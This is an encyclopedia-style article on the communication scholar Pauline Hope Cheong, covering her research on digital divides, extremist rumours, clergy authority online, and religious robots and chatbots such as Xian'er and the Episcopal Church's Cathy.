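# Pauline Hope Cheong: career and research on digital religion, AI and robots

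## Education, university posts and range of research

Pauline Hope Cheong is a communication scholar at Arizona State University, where she is a President's Professor in the Hugh Downs School of Human Communication. Much of her research concerns religious authority, the recognised standing to guide belief and practice, and how new media affect it. She treats authority as something leaders create and maintain through communication, as well as an office they hold. She has studied much the same question about authority throughout her career, as the media changed from websites and blogs to social media, robots and generative AI such as ChatGPT.

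Cheong works mainly in two fields, digital religion and human-machine communication. Digital religion is the study of how religious practice and digital media shape each other, online and offline. It covers prayers posted on Twitter as well as Sunday services where people look up the Bible passage on their phones. Human-machine communication studies exchanges in which a machine is a partner in communication and not only a channel. A chatbot that composes an answer to a parishioner's question is a partner in this sense, whether or not anyone believes it understands the question, while an email program that delivers a pastor's answer is only a channel. Cheong has co-edited collections on digital religion, and her recent writing on religious robots and AI combines the two fields.

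### Education and appointments

The fullest record of Cheong's career is her own curriculum vitae, updated in August 2025, which Arizona State University publishes as *Dr. Pauline Hope Cheong (Biographical Statement)*. She took a BA with honours at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore in 2000, and in 2001 coordinated research there for the World Internet Research Project, which the university ran with the University of California, Los Angeles. She earned an MA in 2003 and a PhD in 2004 from the Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism at the University of Southern California. The Arizona Board of Regents, which governs the state's public universities, gives the same dates for all three degrees.

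In the summer of 2003 Cheong attended the Oxford Internet Institute's doctoral programme at Balliol College, where she presented a paper on media dependency and access in everyday life. In 2004 she held a postdoctoral visiting fellowship awarded jointly by the Social Science Research Council in the United States and the Economic and Social Research Council in Britain. The fellowship probably led to her work on immigration. She spoke at London South Bank University on minority families and social capital in January and April 2005, and published a critical review of the subject with Edwards, Goulbourne and Solomos in 2007.

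Her first faculty post was as an assistant professor at the University at Buffalo, part of the State University of New York, from 2004 to 2008. She moved to Arizona State as an associate professor in August 2008, gained tenure in 2010 and became a full professor in August 2017. From 2019 to 2021 she was also the Hugh Downs School's director of engagement and innovation.

Arizona State University named Cheong a President's Professor, a lifetime appointment, in August 2024. According to ASU News' *3 ASU faculty named 2024 President's Professors* (2024), the university has conferred the title every year since 2006 for innovation in teaching, for drawing original work out of students, and for scholarship. Sarah Tracy, the school's director, singled out Cheong's use of avatars and AI systems to teach students to use the internet ethically and critically. Her most substantial earlier honour is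 the 2016 Zebulon Pearce Distinguished Teaching Award, which is, according to her curriculum vitae, the highest teaching award in a college of more than 3,000 instructors. The Western States Communication Association gave her its Master Teacher Award in 2017.

Cheong appears to have kept the same post since. Its full title is President's Professor of Communication Technologies and Culture, according to the Social Science Research Council's profile *Pauline Hope Cheong*. Arizona State University's research portal lists her publications up to August 2026.

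She has held three visiting posts as a professor:

| Year | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | National University of Singapore | Senior visiting fellow, Department of Communications and New Media |
| 2023 | University of Würzburg, Germany | Visiting professor, under a Bavarian scheme for starting international projects |
| 2024 | University of Zurich, Switzerland | Visiting fellow, Digital Religion(s) research programme |

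Besides her Zurich fellowship, Cheong has served on the scientific advisory board of the University of Zurich's Digital Religion(s) programme since its first phase began in 2021. The second phase runs to 2028. She opened the programme's spring lecture series in February 2024 and gave a keynote on AI and paradox at the university in July 2025. She is also on the board of the International Society for Media, Religion and Culture.

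In her curriculum vitae, Cheong counts more than 120 articles and books and over $3 million in funded projects, from 12 national and international grants on which she was principal or co-principal investigator. She wrote several of the publications with her doctoral students, including some of her work on AI. Yashu Chen, who in 2017 finished a dissertation on internet censorship and civic engagement in China, wrote a 2023 handbook chapter with Cheong on religious human-machine communication. Liming Liu, who Cheong expected would finish a doctorate in 2026 or 2027, is her co-author on studies of churches that use AI.

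### Unequal access and technology in the classroom

Many of Cheong's first publications dealt with the digital divide, the gap between people who have internet access and people who do not. Little of this early work concerned religion. With Jung, Kim and Lin she studied how the social surroundings of adolescents in Seoul, Singapore and Taipei affected their connection to the internet. With Holley Wilkin she wrote about the internet as a source of health information for Hispanic immigrants. A 2007 article on gender in Singapore examined "secondary" digital divides, the differences in skill, confidence and use that remain once people are online. This distinction between having a technology and being able to use it matters for her later work.

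Cheong (2006), in *Communication context, social cohesion and social capital building among hispanic immigrant families*, examined social capital, the resources people can draw on through their ties to others. Scholars usually divide these ties into bonding ties within a group, bridging ties between groups, and linking ties to institutions and people with power. Cheong held focus groups with Hispanic families in mostly Hispanic parts of Los Angeles, at a time when it was popular to think that building more social capital would repair the fractures that immigration and ethnic diversity were supposed to cause. She found that physical, psychological, cultural and economic constraints on daily life hindered families from building social capital, and that local conditions of communication could affect all three kinds of tie. How far social capital helps cohesion would therefore depend on the neighbourhood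 where a family lives.

Focus groups can reveal such obstacles, but they cannot measure how much each one matters or how common it is outside the families who took part. Cheong has made the same kind of argument ever since, that the effect of a resource or device depends on the people and institutions around it. She brought the concept of social capital into her research on religion in 2008, in an article with J. P. H. Poon on religious organisations and the internet.

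A second early subject was technology in teaching. As a graduate student, Cheong worked with the internet researcher William Dutton and with Namkee Park on a study of a university-wide course management system, software through which instructors post readings and collect assignments. Their 2002 conference paper, *New technologies, old practices*, was about the traditional ways people used electronic courseware. Two journal articles followed in 2004, one on the social shaping of such systems and the other on what holds them back. In this work, institutions shape the technology at least as much as it shapes them. Cheong later made a similar claim about AI in churches.

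Cheong returned to classroom research in the 2010s, by which time students had smartphones. In 2016 she published an article with Robert Shuter and Jittaporn Suwinyattichaiporn on how professors manage digital distraction and the challenges to "professorial authority" that come with it. Her 2018 study with Dutta and Shuter dealt with the same problem in Indian classrooms, where the professor has something of the standing of a guru. Professors are in a similar position to clergy, since a student with a phone can check a lecture much as a churchgoer can check a sermon. But Cheong had been writing about religious leaders for several years by 2016, so her religious research more likely influenced the classroom studies than the reverse.

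### Rumours and extremist narratives

From 2009 Cheong also studied the stories that violent extremists tell and the rumours that circulate in conflicts. She and the computer scientist Hasan Davulcu were co-investigators on *Identifying Terrorist Narratives and Counter-Narratives*, a project led by the communication scholar Steven Corman as principal investigator. The Office of Naval Research administered the funding, and the project ran from April 2009 to March 2015, according to Arizona State University's research portal. It was based at the university's Center for Strategic Communication, whose *About us* page dates the grant to 2008, while the portal and Corman's own records date it to 2009.

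The sums were large for communication research. Corman's *Curriculum Vitae* lists an award of $3,592,034 in 2009 and an extension of $250,000 in 2013. Cheong puts the total for all her funded projects at $3 million or more, which is less than the first award alone. Her curriculum vitae does not break down that total, but if it includes this project, much of the money came from security research.

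In a seminar notice titled *Tools for Identifying and Countering Extremist Narratives in Contested Populations*, Corman (2009) complained that academics used the word "narrative" too loosely to help people in the field. The team therefore planned to build a model with four elements (archetypes, story forms, stories and narratives) and use it to structure a database of extremist narratives. They would use methods from both the humanities and linguistics to produce the entries. The team also planned to study "traction", the speed with which a message spreads through media and from person to person. They would collect factors from existing theories of how ideas spread and put them into an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors each follow simple rules. They wanted to find the smallest set of factors that would identify a fast-spreading story.

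While the project was running, Cheong published a book on rumours, *Narrative Landmines* (2012), with the film scholar Daniel Bernardi, the Southeast Asia specialist Chris Lundry and the narrative theorist Scott Ruston. Its cases are a prison break in Singapore, counterinsurgency in Iraq, and rumours that the Indonesian state spread about a dead terrorist. Its central idea is that a rumour can work as a "narrative IED", named after the improvised explosive devices of the Iraq war. Such a rumour costs almost nothing to make, is built from stories already circulating locally, and can wreck an expensive official campaign.

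In an article of the same title, *Narrative Landmines* (Ruston, Lundry, Cheong and colleagues, 2013), the four authors restated the argument as a set of rules for officials. The first rule is that it matters little whether a rumour is true, because people who lack trustworthy news will take rumours as news. It matters more whether the rumour explains events in a way that fits stories people already hold. The third rule concerns the "rumour mosaic", a cluster of separate rumours that support one larger narrative, which the authors regard as a sign of an emerging threat. They consider the threat imminent when a rumour then moves quickly from one medium to another, changing form as it goes. They call this movement transmediation. Their example is the report that Asma al-Assad, the wife of Syria's president, had fled to Russia. The report spread from Twitter to newspapers to political cartoons.

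The article's best example is a rumour that spread in Iraq in 2005, when US-led forces began vaccinating livestock against disease during a drought. The rumour claimed that army veterinarians were poisoning the animals to starve the population. It offered an explanation for the cattle that were dying anyway, fit many existing stories about foreign invaders plundering the country, and disrupted the campaign. In a reply to a reader, Lundry contrasted this with a US Navy mission to inoculate livestock in Ambon, Indonesia, which succeeded despite similar rumours. He credited openness, verification, the trust of local elites, and an understanding of which stories people there already believed.

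That comparison is suggestive but weak evidence. The Iraqi campaign took place under foreign military forces in an area known as the "Triangle of Death", and the Indonesian one did not, so the two missions differed in far more than how they handled rumours. The rules are also based on rumours that caught on. Without a comparable set of rumours that formed a mosaic or jumped between media and then faded, an official cannot know how often these warning signs would be false alarms. Another reader of the article objected to the metaphor itself, arguing that the military is too easily drawn to anything with the word "weapon" attached. In 2013 the International and Intercultural Communication Division of the National Communication Association, which represents Cheong's own discipline, named the book the outstanding co-authored book of the year.

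Cheong's security research overlapped in time with her religious research, and both concerned whether people believe those in authority. In Iraq, many people believed the rumour rather than the government spokesman, even though he held office and had the official facts. They judged what they heard by what they already knew and whom they already trusted. Clergy are also among the people whose standing depends on being believed, and the internet had given their followers many other voices to listen to. The Religious Studies Project, which interviewed Cheong for a podcast in 2013, described her interests in those years as leadership, influence and the distribution of wealth, which she studied among religious communities, extremist groups, young people, immigrants and elites.

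## Research on clergy authority online, and the edited books

Scholars of digital religion disagree about what happens to clergy's authority once their followers can look up any teaching online. Some think the internet undermines religious leaders because it lets anyone speak on religious matters. Others think it extends leaders' reach and strengthens their standing. Cheong began close to the second view but now holds that the internet does both at once, and that leaders must manage the resulting tensions.

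### Three views of the internet's effect on clergy

The first argument for decline is that believers can now use a search engine to find much of what they once depended on a priest or rabbi to tell them. Ruth Tsuria, who studies digital religion, argues in SSRC's *Technology as a Challenge to Authority* (2025) that online authority shifts from expertise to "aggregation", meaning volume and popularity begin to count for more than training. In an early study, Tsuria and the media scholar Heidi Campbell found that many rabbis had started to judge their own authority by how many questions they had answered online. Clergy can also lose income. In *A Holy Influence*, a 2021 Fuller Studio essay, Cheong gives the example of independent vendors of Hindu puja (worship) services, who compete with temple priests for devotees' money.

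Some of the best evidence for this view comes from believers. In Fuller Studio's *Religious Adherents as Power Brokers of Religious Authority in the Digital Age*, Paulo Oliveira, who interviewed more than a dozen college students in the United Arab Emirates, describes a young Muslim woman among them who collected fatwas, or legal opinions, from online services. She showed them to her family as proof that she could travel alone and attend a mixed-gender university. She won both arguments, still relying on religious experts but choosing them herself.

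On the second view, clergy adapt to new media and often control them. Cheong describes churches that turn off the comments on their videos and leaders who steer online messages back towards face-to-face mentoring. Churches in India have adopted smartphone apps to draw members closer. Her best example is Confession, a $1.99 app that helps Catholics track their sins. Cheong and Ess point out in their *Introduction* to a 2012 book that a bishop gave the app an imprimatur, the Church's official permission to publish, and that its users must still see a priest for absolution.

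In a 2022 textbook chapter Cheong called these two views the logics of "disjuncture and displacement" and of "continuity and complementarity". She added a third, "dialectic and paradox", in which opposing forces act on a leader at the same time. It fits cases where one change both helps and harms. In the Fuller Studio essay Cheong cites Jennifer Kaluzny, a rabbi who led a funeral over Zoom for the first time in 16 years of ministry. The software let Kaluzny reach the mourners, but she felt that she had handed control of a sacred moment to her laptop. Imams in Indonesia gain followers through social media, but have to judge how long they can leave a message unanswered before the sender is disappointed. Leaders of small congregations told Cheong they felt pressure to make their livestreams look as professional as those of megachurches.

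The third view's weakness is that it fits both a rise and a fall in authority, unless someone specifies when to expect each. Tsuria begins to do this by asking how people have built and used a given site. If the leadership edits every story and allows no comments, it keeps its power. A debate on social media spreads control more widely, and a popular influencer with no religious training can overturn the hierarchy.

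### Interviews with leaders in Singapore

Cheong's early research gave more support to the second view. In 2007 she and Randolph Kluver published a study of how leaders of five religions in Singapore regarded the internet. The leaders mostly described it as a useful and neutral tool that they could adopt for religious purposes. A Muslim lecturer told them that Islam "is always for progress", and a Protestant pastor said that the church had to move with the times. Cheong and Kluver contrasted these findings with secularisation theory, which holds that religion weakens as societies modernise.

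Singapore's government had promoted computing for decades, so leaders there had some reason to sound enthusiastic. But in *Swipe, Click, and Pray*, a report on ten religions in Singapore, Batrisyia, Huan and colleagues (2026) note that some communities are keen to work online and others much less so.

Cheong then worked with two geographers, Jessie Poon of the University at Buffalo and Shirlena Huang of the National University of Singapore. *Religious Communication and Epistemic Authority of Leaders in Wired Faith Organizations* (Cheong, Huang and Poon 2011) examines how the internet affects epistemic authority, the standing to say what counts as religious knowledge. The three researchers interviewed Protestant pastors in depth and found that online competition had moved some of this authority away from the local church. Pastors faced losing professional status, legitimacy and control over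 their work. But they also gained a new role as "strategic arbiters" of religious knowledge, and online contact with their congregations' social networks could strengthen their credibility.

Connelly (2013), in *Authority Online*, explains that this arbitration requires clergy to choose among competing online texts and interpret them, including texts that members of the congregation bring to them. A pastor who once only had to teach must now also respond to what people have read elsewhere. The study is an early step towards Cheong's third position, since the same amount of online information both threatens pastors and gives them new work.

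For a companion study, *Cultivating Online and Offline Pathways to Enlightenment* (2011), Cheong, Huang and Poon interviewed Buddhist leaders in Singapore. They studied clergy in established organisations, whereas earlier research on Buddhism and the internet had relied mainly on observing what people did online. They found that the clergy's authority depended on coordinating online and offline communication. According to the National University of Singapore's 2017 plain-language summary, with the same title, the leaders acted as guides to both online and offline sources and did not force an argument about who the proper authority was.

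This choice of interviewees leaves out people like those at the Buddha Center, a site in the virtual world Second Life that Connelly studied. Visitors meditate and spin prayer wheels through avatars. Ordained monks and nuns lead many of the sessions, but the centre belongs to no single school, and one of its founders speaks of a "universal Buddhism". The tradition that ordained the clergy may matter less in such a place, even though they keep their role.

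Leaders also have an interest in describing themselves as still in charge, and these interviews do not include people who have stopped consulting them. Phil Towne, in a response to Cheong in Fuller Studio, reports asking people during doctoral research how they would look for answers to spiritual questions. They named friends and community first, the internet second and religious institutions last. Towne does not give the size of the survey, so it is weak evidence, but Towne identifies a real gap, because pastors can arbitrate between texts only for people who bring the texts to them.

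### Authority as communication

These studies rest on a particular account of authority. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority: tradition, legal office and charisma. A hereditary priest relies on tradition, a bishop appointed under church law on legal office, and a prophet on charisma, meaning followers' belief in the prophet's extraordinary gifts. Cheong describes tradition and legal office as stable and charisma as fluid. She criticizes Weber's scheme as mostly static because it covers the grounds of authority but little of how leaders and followers maintain it from day to day.

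Cheong's alternative begins with an idea from Bruce Lincoln, a historian of religions, that authority is an unequal relationship which both sides acknowledge. A bishop whom everyone ignores still holds the office but has very little authority in this sense. People acknowledge the relationship through what they say and do, such as asking for a ruling or deferring to one. Over time, these exchanges give the leader legitimacy and the group a common purpose. Cheong calls this process "authoring", a term from the organisational scholars James Taylor and Elizabeth Van Every.

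Followers can make an absent leader present by citing that leader's words or name, which Cheong and her co-authors call invocation. New media matter to authority because they give followers more occasions to invoke a leader and more rivals to cite.

Cheong differs from Weber less than it first seems, because Weber also thought that charisma lasts only as long as followers recognise it. Cheong in effect extends this point to priests and bishops, who must still work to be recognised despite holding office.

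She developed the idea of invocation with Boris Brummans and Jennie Hwang of the Université de Montréal, in studies of the Buddhist Compassion Relief (Tzu Chi) Foundation. Tzu Chi is a charity from Taiwan with, by some estimates, more than 10 million members in over 50 countries. Most of them can rarely meet its founder, a nun named Master Cheng Yen. Brummans, Hwang and Cheong (2013), in *Mindful authoring through invocation*, argue that the organisation's leaders make themselves its legitimate authors by invoking Cheng Yen in daily interactions, and that each invocation both draws on her authority and renews it.

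In *Faith-Based Nongovernmental Environmental Organizing in Action* (2016), Brummans, Cheong and Hwang later studied how this works in practice through VERO, a campaign for vegetarianism run by Tzu Chi's student volunteers in Singapore. They analysed 208 Facebook posts from 2011 to 2014. Cheong interviewed 12 leaders and volunteers, for 500 minutes in total, and spent 80 hours observing.

The campaign's coordinator, Zing Quan, got up early to watch Cheng Yen's daily address, which Tzu Chi broadcast by satellite from Taiwan at 5:30 a.m. He repeated her saying that one life can yield boundless good, and said that invoking her helped the organisers reconcile different views and set aside personal opinions. Cheng Yen could therefore influence a dispute she never heard about, if one volunteer quoted her and another accepted the quotation as a reason to give way. The volunteers also posted a video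 in which she explains her "2/8 principle" of eating until 80 per cent full and giving the money saved to charity.

Invocation may have done more for the volunteers than for the people they wanted to recruit. To attract newcomers, the organisers mostly used games modelled on television shows. One organiser explained that young people might find an hour's lecture boring. The founder had vowed to collect pledges for 100,000 meatless meals in six months. The organisers said nearly 400 young people pledged, which would make about 40,000 meals at the campaign's usual 100 meals each. Facebook posts fell from 74 in 2012 to 26 in 2014. We can't tell whether quoting Cheng Yen made a difference, because the study has no comparison group that did the same work without her words.

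Tzu Chi is also an easy case for the theory, because its founder is famous and admired and its volunteers already want to quote her. An unpopular bishop would be a harder test. *Recycling Stories* (2020), by the same three authors, extends the idea by treating a mantra, a short phrase that condenses an inspiring story about the organisation, as another device for invocation.

Clergy can invoke authority as well as receive it. In *Tweet the Message?*, Cheong (2014) studied the Twitter feed of one megachurch leader with a global following. Some tweets quoted Scripture, some remixed or interpreted it, and others were aphorisms inspired by it. The practice was partly old, since believers had long condensed the Bible into short, cheap publications. But on Twitter a verse and a pastor's own saying can appear one after the other in the same format, and readers may give the saying some of the verse's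 authority. Studying a single feed can identify these techniques, but not whether they led readers to take the pastor's words more seriously.

### The edited books

Cheong has probably influenced the field as much through editing as through her own studies. She edited *Digital Religion, Social Media and Culture* (2012) with Peter Fischer-Nielsen, Stefan Gelfgren and the philosopher Charles Ess. The book grew out of a conference at Aarhus University in Denmark in January 2010. Cheong and Ess wrote that more than seven years had passed since the last major volume on religion and computer-mediated communication. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter had appeared in that time.

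The book has three sections, on theory, empirical research, and history and theology. Several contributors argue against the 1990s idea that life online is a separate world that might replace the offline one. Campbell sets out her theory of the "religious-social shaping of technology", an account of how religious communities negotiate their use of new media. Fischer-Nielsen examines how pastors in Denmark, where about 4 per cent of people regularly attend church, respond to the internet. Mark Johns reports that most people who joined religious groups on Facebook did nothing more after joining. In the introduction, Cheong and Ess conclude that new media more often transform existing practices than overthrow them. They call their approach "dialectical", several years before Cheong named the third logic.

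The word probably came from intercultural communication. Cheong had published an article with Kishonna Gray on "mediated intercultural dialectics" in 2011, and in 2012 she edited *New Media and Intercultural Communication* with Leah Macfadyen and Judith Martin. Martin had helped develop a dialectical approach to culture in the 1990s. The book is mainly about identity, community and politics rather than religion. Cheong and Ess cite it as evidence that the pattern they found in religion, more adjustment than revolution, also holds elsewhere.

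*The Oxford Handbook of Digital Religion* (2024), edited with Campbell, is much larger, with 37 chapters in six parts. It covers Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism, Islam and Judaism, and its chapters on identity range from digital games to the hidden religious lives of LGBTQIA+ people. In 2013 Cheong wrote, in a passage that the Religious Studies Project quotes, that there were few studies of religious authority online compared with studies of community and identity, and "no comprehensive theory" of it. Eleven years later, the handbook devoted one of its six parts to authority. Cheong's chapter opens that part, and the chapter's subtitle, "Dialectical Tensions and Paradoxes in Religious Organizing", emphasizes her third position. Campbell's chapter comes next and covers the new kinds of leader who emerge online.

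Theo Pleizier, reviewing the handbook in the journal *Theologia Reformata*, praised its depth and wrote that it portrays all the religions of the world. This slightly overstates its coverage. The Portobello Bookshop, which quotes his remark, also prints a description of the book that names only the five major religions and some of their subgroups. Researchers outside religious studies have also begun to use the handbook. The RSIS (2026) report on Singapore, from a school of international studies, cites its introduction.

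### Responses and criticism

The fullest discussion of Cheong's ideas by other scholars is in Fuller Studio's *Religious Authority in Hyperconnected Times* (2021), where seven of them replied to her 2021 essay. Some of the seven had worked with her before. Ess had edited a book with her, and Bala Musa had written a chapter for it.

Ess, in Fuller Studio, called the essay one of the very best introductions to the subject, but thought the history of media was more complicated than a story of moral panic. Protestant reformers used printing to bypass priests and the pope, and established a new form of authority based on reading the Bible. Conservative American Protestants and Catholics later took quickly to radio, film and television. These examples complicate all three positions, because a new medium can weaken one set of leaders while it creates another. Asking whether "clergy" gain or lose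 hides that shift, which is the most important change in such cases.

Towne doubts that the methods of control Cheong describes will last. A church that turns off comments is working against a platform designed for participation, and it cannot control what people do with its sermons once they circulate online. Towne expects religious leaders to become more like tour guides than gurus, and does not see this as entirely a loss.

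Oliveira's most fundamental objection is that Cheong studies how leaders try to exercise influence, when a leader has only as much power as followers confer. Cheong's own theory is very similar, since it makes authority depend on acknowledgement, but much of her evidence doesn't show how followers come to acknowledge a leader. The Singapore studies rely on interviews with leaders, and the followers in the Tzu Chi studies are volunteers who have already accepted Cheng Yen as their teacher. To find out how people confer authority, researchers would need to study believers like the student in the Emirates, who compare several authorities and accept only some of them.

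## The robot monk studies and the question of replacing clergy

Cheong turned to robots in the late 2010s, when a few temples and churches began to display machines that could chant, preach or give blessings. Newspaper headlines predicted that these machines would take priests' jobs. Cheong responded much as she had to similar predictions about the internet, arguing that religious leaders largely decide how their institutions use a new technology and can gain authority from it. Most of her evidence comes from Xian'er, a two-foot-tall robot monk at Longquan, a Buddhist monastery on the outskirts of Beijing.

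### From blogs to robots

Cheong's work on robots was closely related to her earlier work on websites, because someone has to supply the answers that a robot gives to religious questions. At Longquan, many of the answers came from a blog that the abbot, Master Xuecheng, had kept for more than ten years. Longquan and Tzu Chi, the charity whose volunteers Cheong had studied in Singapore, also both follow humanistic Buddhism, which teaches that Buddhists should work to improve life in this world.

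In this period, Cheong spoke publicly more about data than about machines. In a 2019 lecture at Fuller Theological Seminary, which Fuller Studio (2020) later posted as a podcast, she discussed what "datafication", the conversion of ever more of daily life into data, means for religious life and mission. In 2020 she published a handbook chapter on religious datafication, in which leaders decide what data mean, select the material that trains a model and check the results. She had already visited Longquan before the lecture, so the talk was probably part of her research on robots rather than its starting point.

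### The argument that machines will replace clergy

In 2019 William Young, a computer scientist and ordained minister, made a detailed case for taking automated clergy seriously. Preaching and pastoral care take up about half of a pastor's working time, and Young thought that software could eventually do both. For sermons, Young imagined four steps:

1. Spelling, grammar and syntax checkers keep improving.
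2. Automated research assistants gather material from the web on a topic or outline that the pastor supplies.
3. Planning software produces an outline, and a person fills it in.
4. AI systems write the whole sermon.

The argument is persuasive because each step goes only a little further than the one before. A pastor who already uses a grammar checker has no obvious reason to refuse a research assistant. Pastoral care looks harder to automate, but Young cited studies in which people confided more in a machine than in a human therapist, apparently because they felt less embarrassed.

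Cheong treats Young's steps as a forecast that machines will eventually replace preachers. Young was more cautious, writing that churches would not be buying robots to fill vacant pulpits in the foreseeable future and that fully automated sermons were probably decades away. Young also saw little profit in developing them, since most American churches have only one full-time employee. Young expected church software to be adapted from commercial writing tools.

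The prediction about commercial tools was right, but the timetable was much too slow, as Young's fourth step took only about four years. In the summer of 2023, about 300 people at St. Paul's Church in Bavaria watched figures on a screen deliver sermons that Jonas Simmerlein, a University of Vienna theologian, had produced with ChatGPT. Cheong describes the service in The Conversation and quotes one person who found "no heart and no soul" in it. A machine's ability to write sermons does not by itself put a pastor out of work, and Cheong's theory is about what happens between that ability emerging and a pastor losing a job.

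### Bounded religious automation

Cheong took the core of the theory from Peter Fleming, an organisation scholar then at City, University of London. In *Robots and Organization Studies*, Fleming (2018) asked why jobs had not disappeared after decades of computerisation. His answer was "bounded automation", a term adapted from Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason within the limits of the information they have and can process. Fleming argued that the main limits on automation likewise lie in the machine's surroundings.

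Low wages can limit automation. In Delhi a man will dive into a blocked sewer for £3.50 a day, so nobody buys the machines that do this work in London. Workers' power also affects whether employers automate. They may do it to get rid of a militant workforce, as at the Port Botany container terminal in Sydney, but a strong enough union can make automation too expensive to attempt. Automation also depends on whether people will accept a machine doing the task. Boeing's chief technology officer was confident that the company could build an airliner that flies itself, but passengers might refuse to board it.

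Fleming mentions Xian'er in passing, along with BlessU-2, a German robot that gives blessings in five languages. Fleming thinks it is a mistake to assume that churches will use such robots widely just because a robot can give a benediction.

Cheong applied the idea to religion in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Communication Inquiry*. She calls her version "bounded religious automation" and claims that the people, institutions and power relations around religious AI limit and steer it. She writes much more about power than about wages, and her conclusion is more optimistic than Fleming's. Fleming expected work to survive automation but to become worse paid and less skilled, because employers hold most of the power. In Cheong's account the clergy hold most of the power, so an abbot who commissions a robot is in the position of Fleming's employer and has little to fear from it. A junior monk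 or a paid parish assistant might have more to fear, and the theory is less reassuring for them.

### What Xian'er could do

Xian'er began in 2013 as a cartoon novice drawn by a Longquan monk, Master Xianfan. "Xian" means virtuous, and "er" means dumb but is also a term of endearment. The temple built the robot with university AI experts and a technology company, and unveiled it on 1 October 2015. According to Religion News Service's *Chinese robot monk blends science and Buddhism* (2016), it could then answer about 20 simple questions and perform seven motions. When Cheong visited in June 2018, its database held more than 100,000 questions.

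She published the results in *Religion, Robots and Rectitude* in April 2020, although her curriculum vitae gives the year as 2021. The study is about what the robot made possible for visitors and where it failed. Cheong's team talked to the robot, interviewed ten priests and volunteers, and spent more than 100 hours on Chinese and English reports, films and social media. She organised the findings by "affordances", the actions an object makes possible for its users.

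| Affordance | What the robot offered | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Searchability | Answers to spiritual questions, by voice or touch screen | Brief answers, misheard questions, very little English |
| Multimediality | Chants, songs, temple bells and a meditation timer | Noise and crowds in the room where it stood |
| Liveliness | Small talk, dancing and movement on command | A short battery life and trouble with uneven paths |
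| Extendibility | The same character as a chatbot on the messaging app WeChat | Staff control over who could see the robot |

The robot was weakest at conversation. When a researcher asked what it least liked to do, it took the question to be about what it liked to eat. The visitors repeated and reworded their questions until temple assistants fetched a wireless microphone. When asked how to find contentment, the robot recommended gratitude and cherishing the people around you, which was sound advice but offered little discussion. Once its battery fell below 20 per cent, it stopped moving and announced that it needed to refuel. It spent most of its time recharging, or "meditating", in a broom closet.

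The robot did better as an attraction. Visitors came to be photographed with it, and children asked for it as soon as they entered the room. After watching a visitor leave smiling, a volunteer in the publicity department thought that her department might one day no longer be needed. *Religion, Robots and Rectitude* mentions no other job that anyone at the temple imagined the robot taking. A senior priest told the researchers that the robot had no soul and therefore could not provide "soul care".

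Cheong concluded that such robots can support religious education and attract people who know little about Buddhism. The evidence for the second point is limited. It comes mainly from temple staff and from visitors quoted in the press, and Cheong recommended interviewing visitors in later research. The exchanges she quotes from her own visit all took place on one day, 20 June 2018.

### Who controlled the robot

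In the 2021 article, Cheong returned to Xian'er, this time to ask who controlled the robot and whether it strengthened or weakened the clergy. She identified preaching, invocation and branding as three practices through which the temple's leaders kept their authority.

Preaching came first because it gave the robot its purpose. Xuecheng, who was also president of the Buddhist Association of China, taught that Buddhism should keep up with the times and that science and spirituality did not have to conflict. This made work on the robot a religious duty, and many volunteers described it as a way of practising Buddhism. It also settled the robot's rank, since monks called Xian'er an assistant and a host for visitors, and the question of whether it was a rival did not arise.

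The robot now performed invocation, a practice that Cheong had studied among Tzu Chi's volunteers. It drew its answers from Buddhist books and from Xuecheng's sermons and blog, so a visitor who asked about suffering might hear the abbot's teaching in the voice of a nine-year-old boy. The volunteers who prepared the robot's answers also consulted Xuecheng's instructions. One volunteer, Luo, said that the work made him more respectful.

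Cheong's favourite example is the robot's reply when it could not understand a question: "Wait, I will ask my Master." She reads this reply as raising the abbot's standing, because it refers the visitor to a person who knows more.

The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Cheong draws. In *Religion, Robots and Rectitude* she lists a version of this reply with "Please repeat" and "Please continue", among the canned responses the robot gave when it could not process speech. The reply also fits the cartoon, in which Xian'er is a novice taught by a learned master. Some visitors may have taken it as a joke or an error message, and Cheong did not ask them. Because the robot's makers could have given it a different line, the reply is good evidence of who controlled the script, but much weaker evidence that visitors came to respect the abbot more.

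The temple used the character Xian'er in its branding, including on the wooden signs to the library and cafeteria. The robot had its own name card with a code that linked to the chatbot. Monks and volunteers accompanied the robot to conferences and festivals. At the temple, staff decided who could meet it, and they turned away *The New York Times* because they were preparing the robot for another audience.

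### From robot monks to chatbots

Cheong took the argument to a wider public in September 2023 with an article for The Conversation, which Religion News Service also ran as *AI won't be replacing your priest, minister, rabbi or imam* (2023). She argued that machines will need clergy to approve the use of AI, direct how people communicate with it, and write ethical guidelines for it. As examples of approval, she cited Xian'er and Mindar, an android that preaches the Heart Sutra at the Kodai-ji temple in Kyoto. Mindar cost about $1 million, and the temple's head priest named it after Kannon, the goddess of mercy. As an example of direction, she cited the Grand Mosque in Saudi Arabia, where robots answer questions about ritual in 11 languages and can connect visitors to Islamic scholars by video.

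The guidelines Cheong pointed to are less relevant to the question of replacing clergy. They are a 140-page handbook on AI ethics for technology companies, which a Vatican body released with Santa Clara University that June. The handbook may influence how companies build AI, but a company could follow all of it and still sell a program that writes sermons.

The same summer, Cheong and Heidi Campbell edited *Thinking Tools on AI, Religion & Culture* (2023), a free e-book of short essays. In the introduction, they complained that white men with alarming predictions dominated the public debate about AI, and that its more optimistic voices were often hostile to religion. They invited only women to contribute, from PhD students to senior professors. Cheong's own chapter states her position more carefully than the newspaper version. She accepts that machines could perform various religious practices,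 but argues that leaders determine which ones to automate. She also warns that these decisions can tie a religious group to particular technology platforms and, in a point that brings her closer to Fleming, that caring for robots may create more work for people.

In *(Re)membering Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 essay for the Social Science Research Council, Cheong examined Cathy, a chatbot for the Episcopal Church whose name stands for "Churchy Answers That Help You". Cathy runs on ChatGPT but gives priority to a library of church sources, including the Book of Common Prayer and more than 1,000 pages from the church's website. The Reverend Lorenzo Lebrija, one of its two main developers, said this helps the chatbot avoid making things up. When users ask for advice, Cathy often suggests that they also speak to a priest, spiritual adviser or counsellor.

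Cathy supports Cheong's claim better than Xian'er does. The robot monk mentioned its master because it had failed to understand, while Cathy refers people to clergy even though it can produce a fluent answer. Its developers presumably wanted these referrals, but their control is limited because the church does not own the underlying model.

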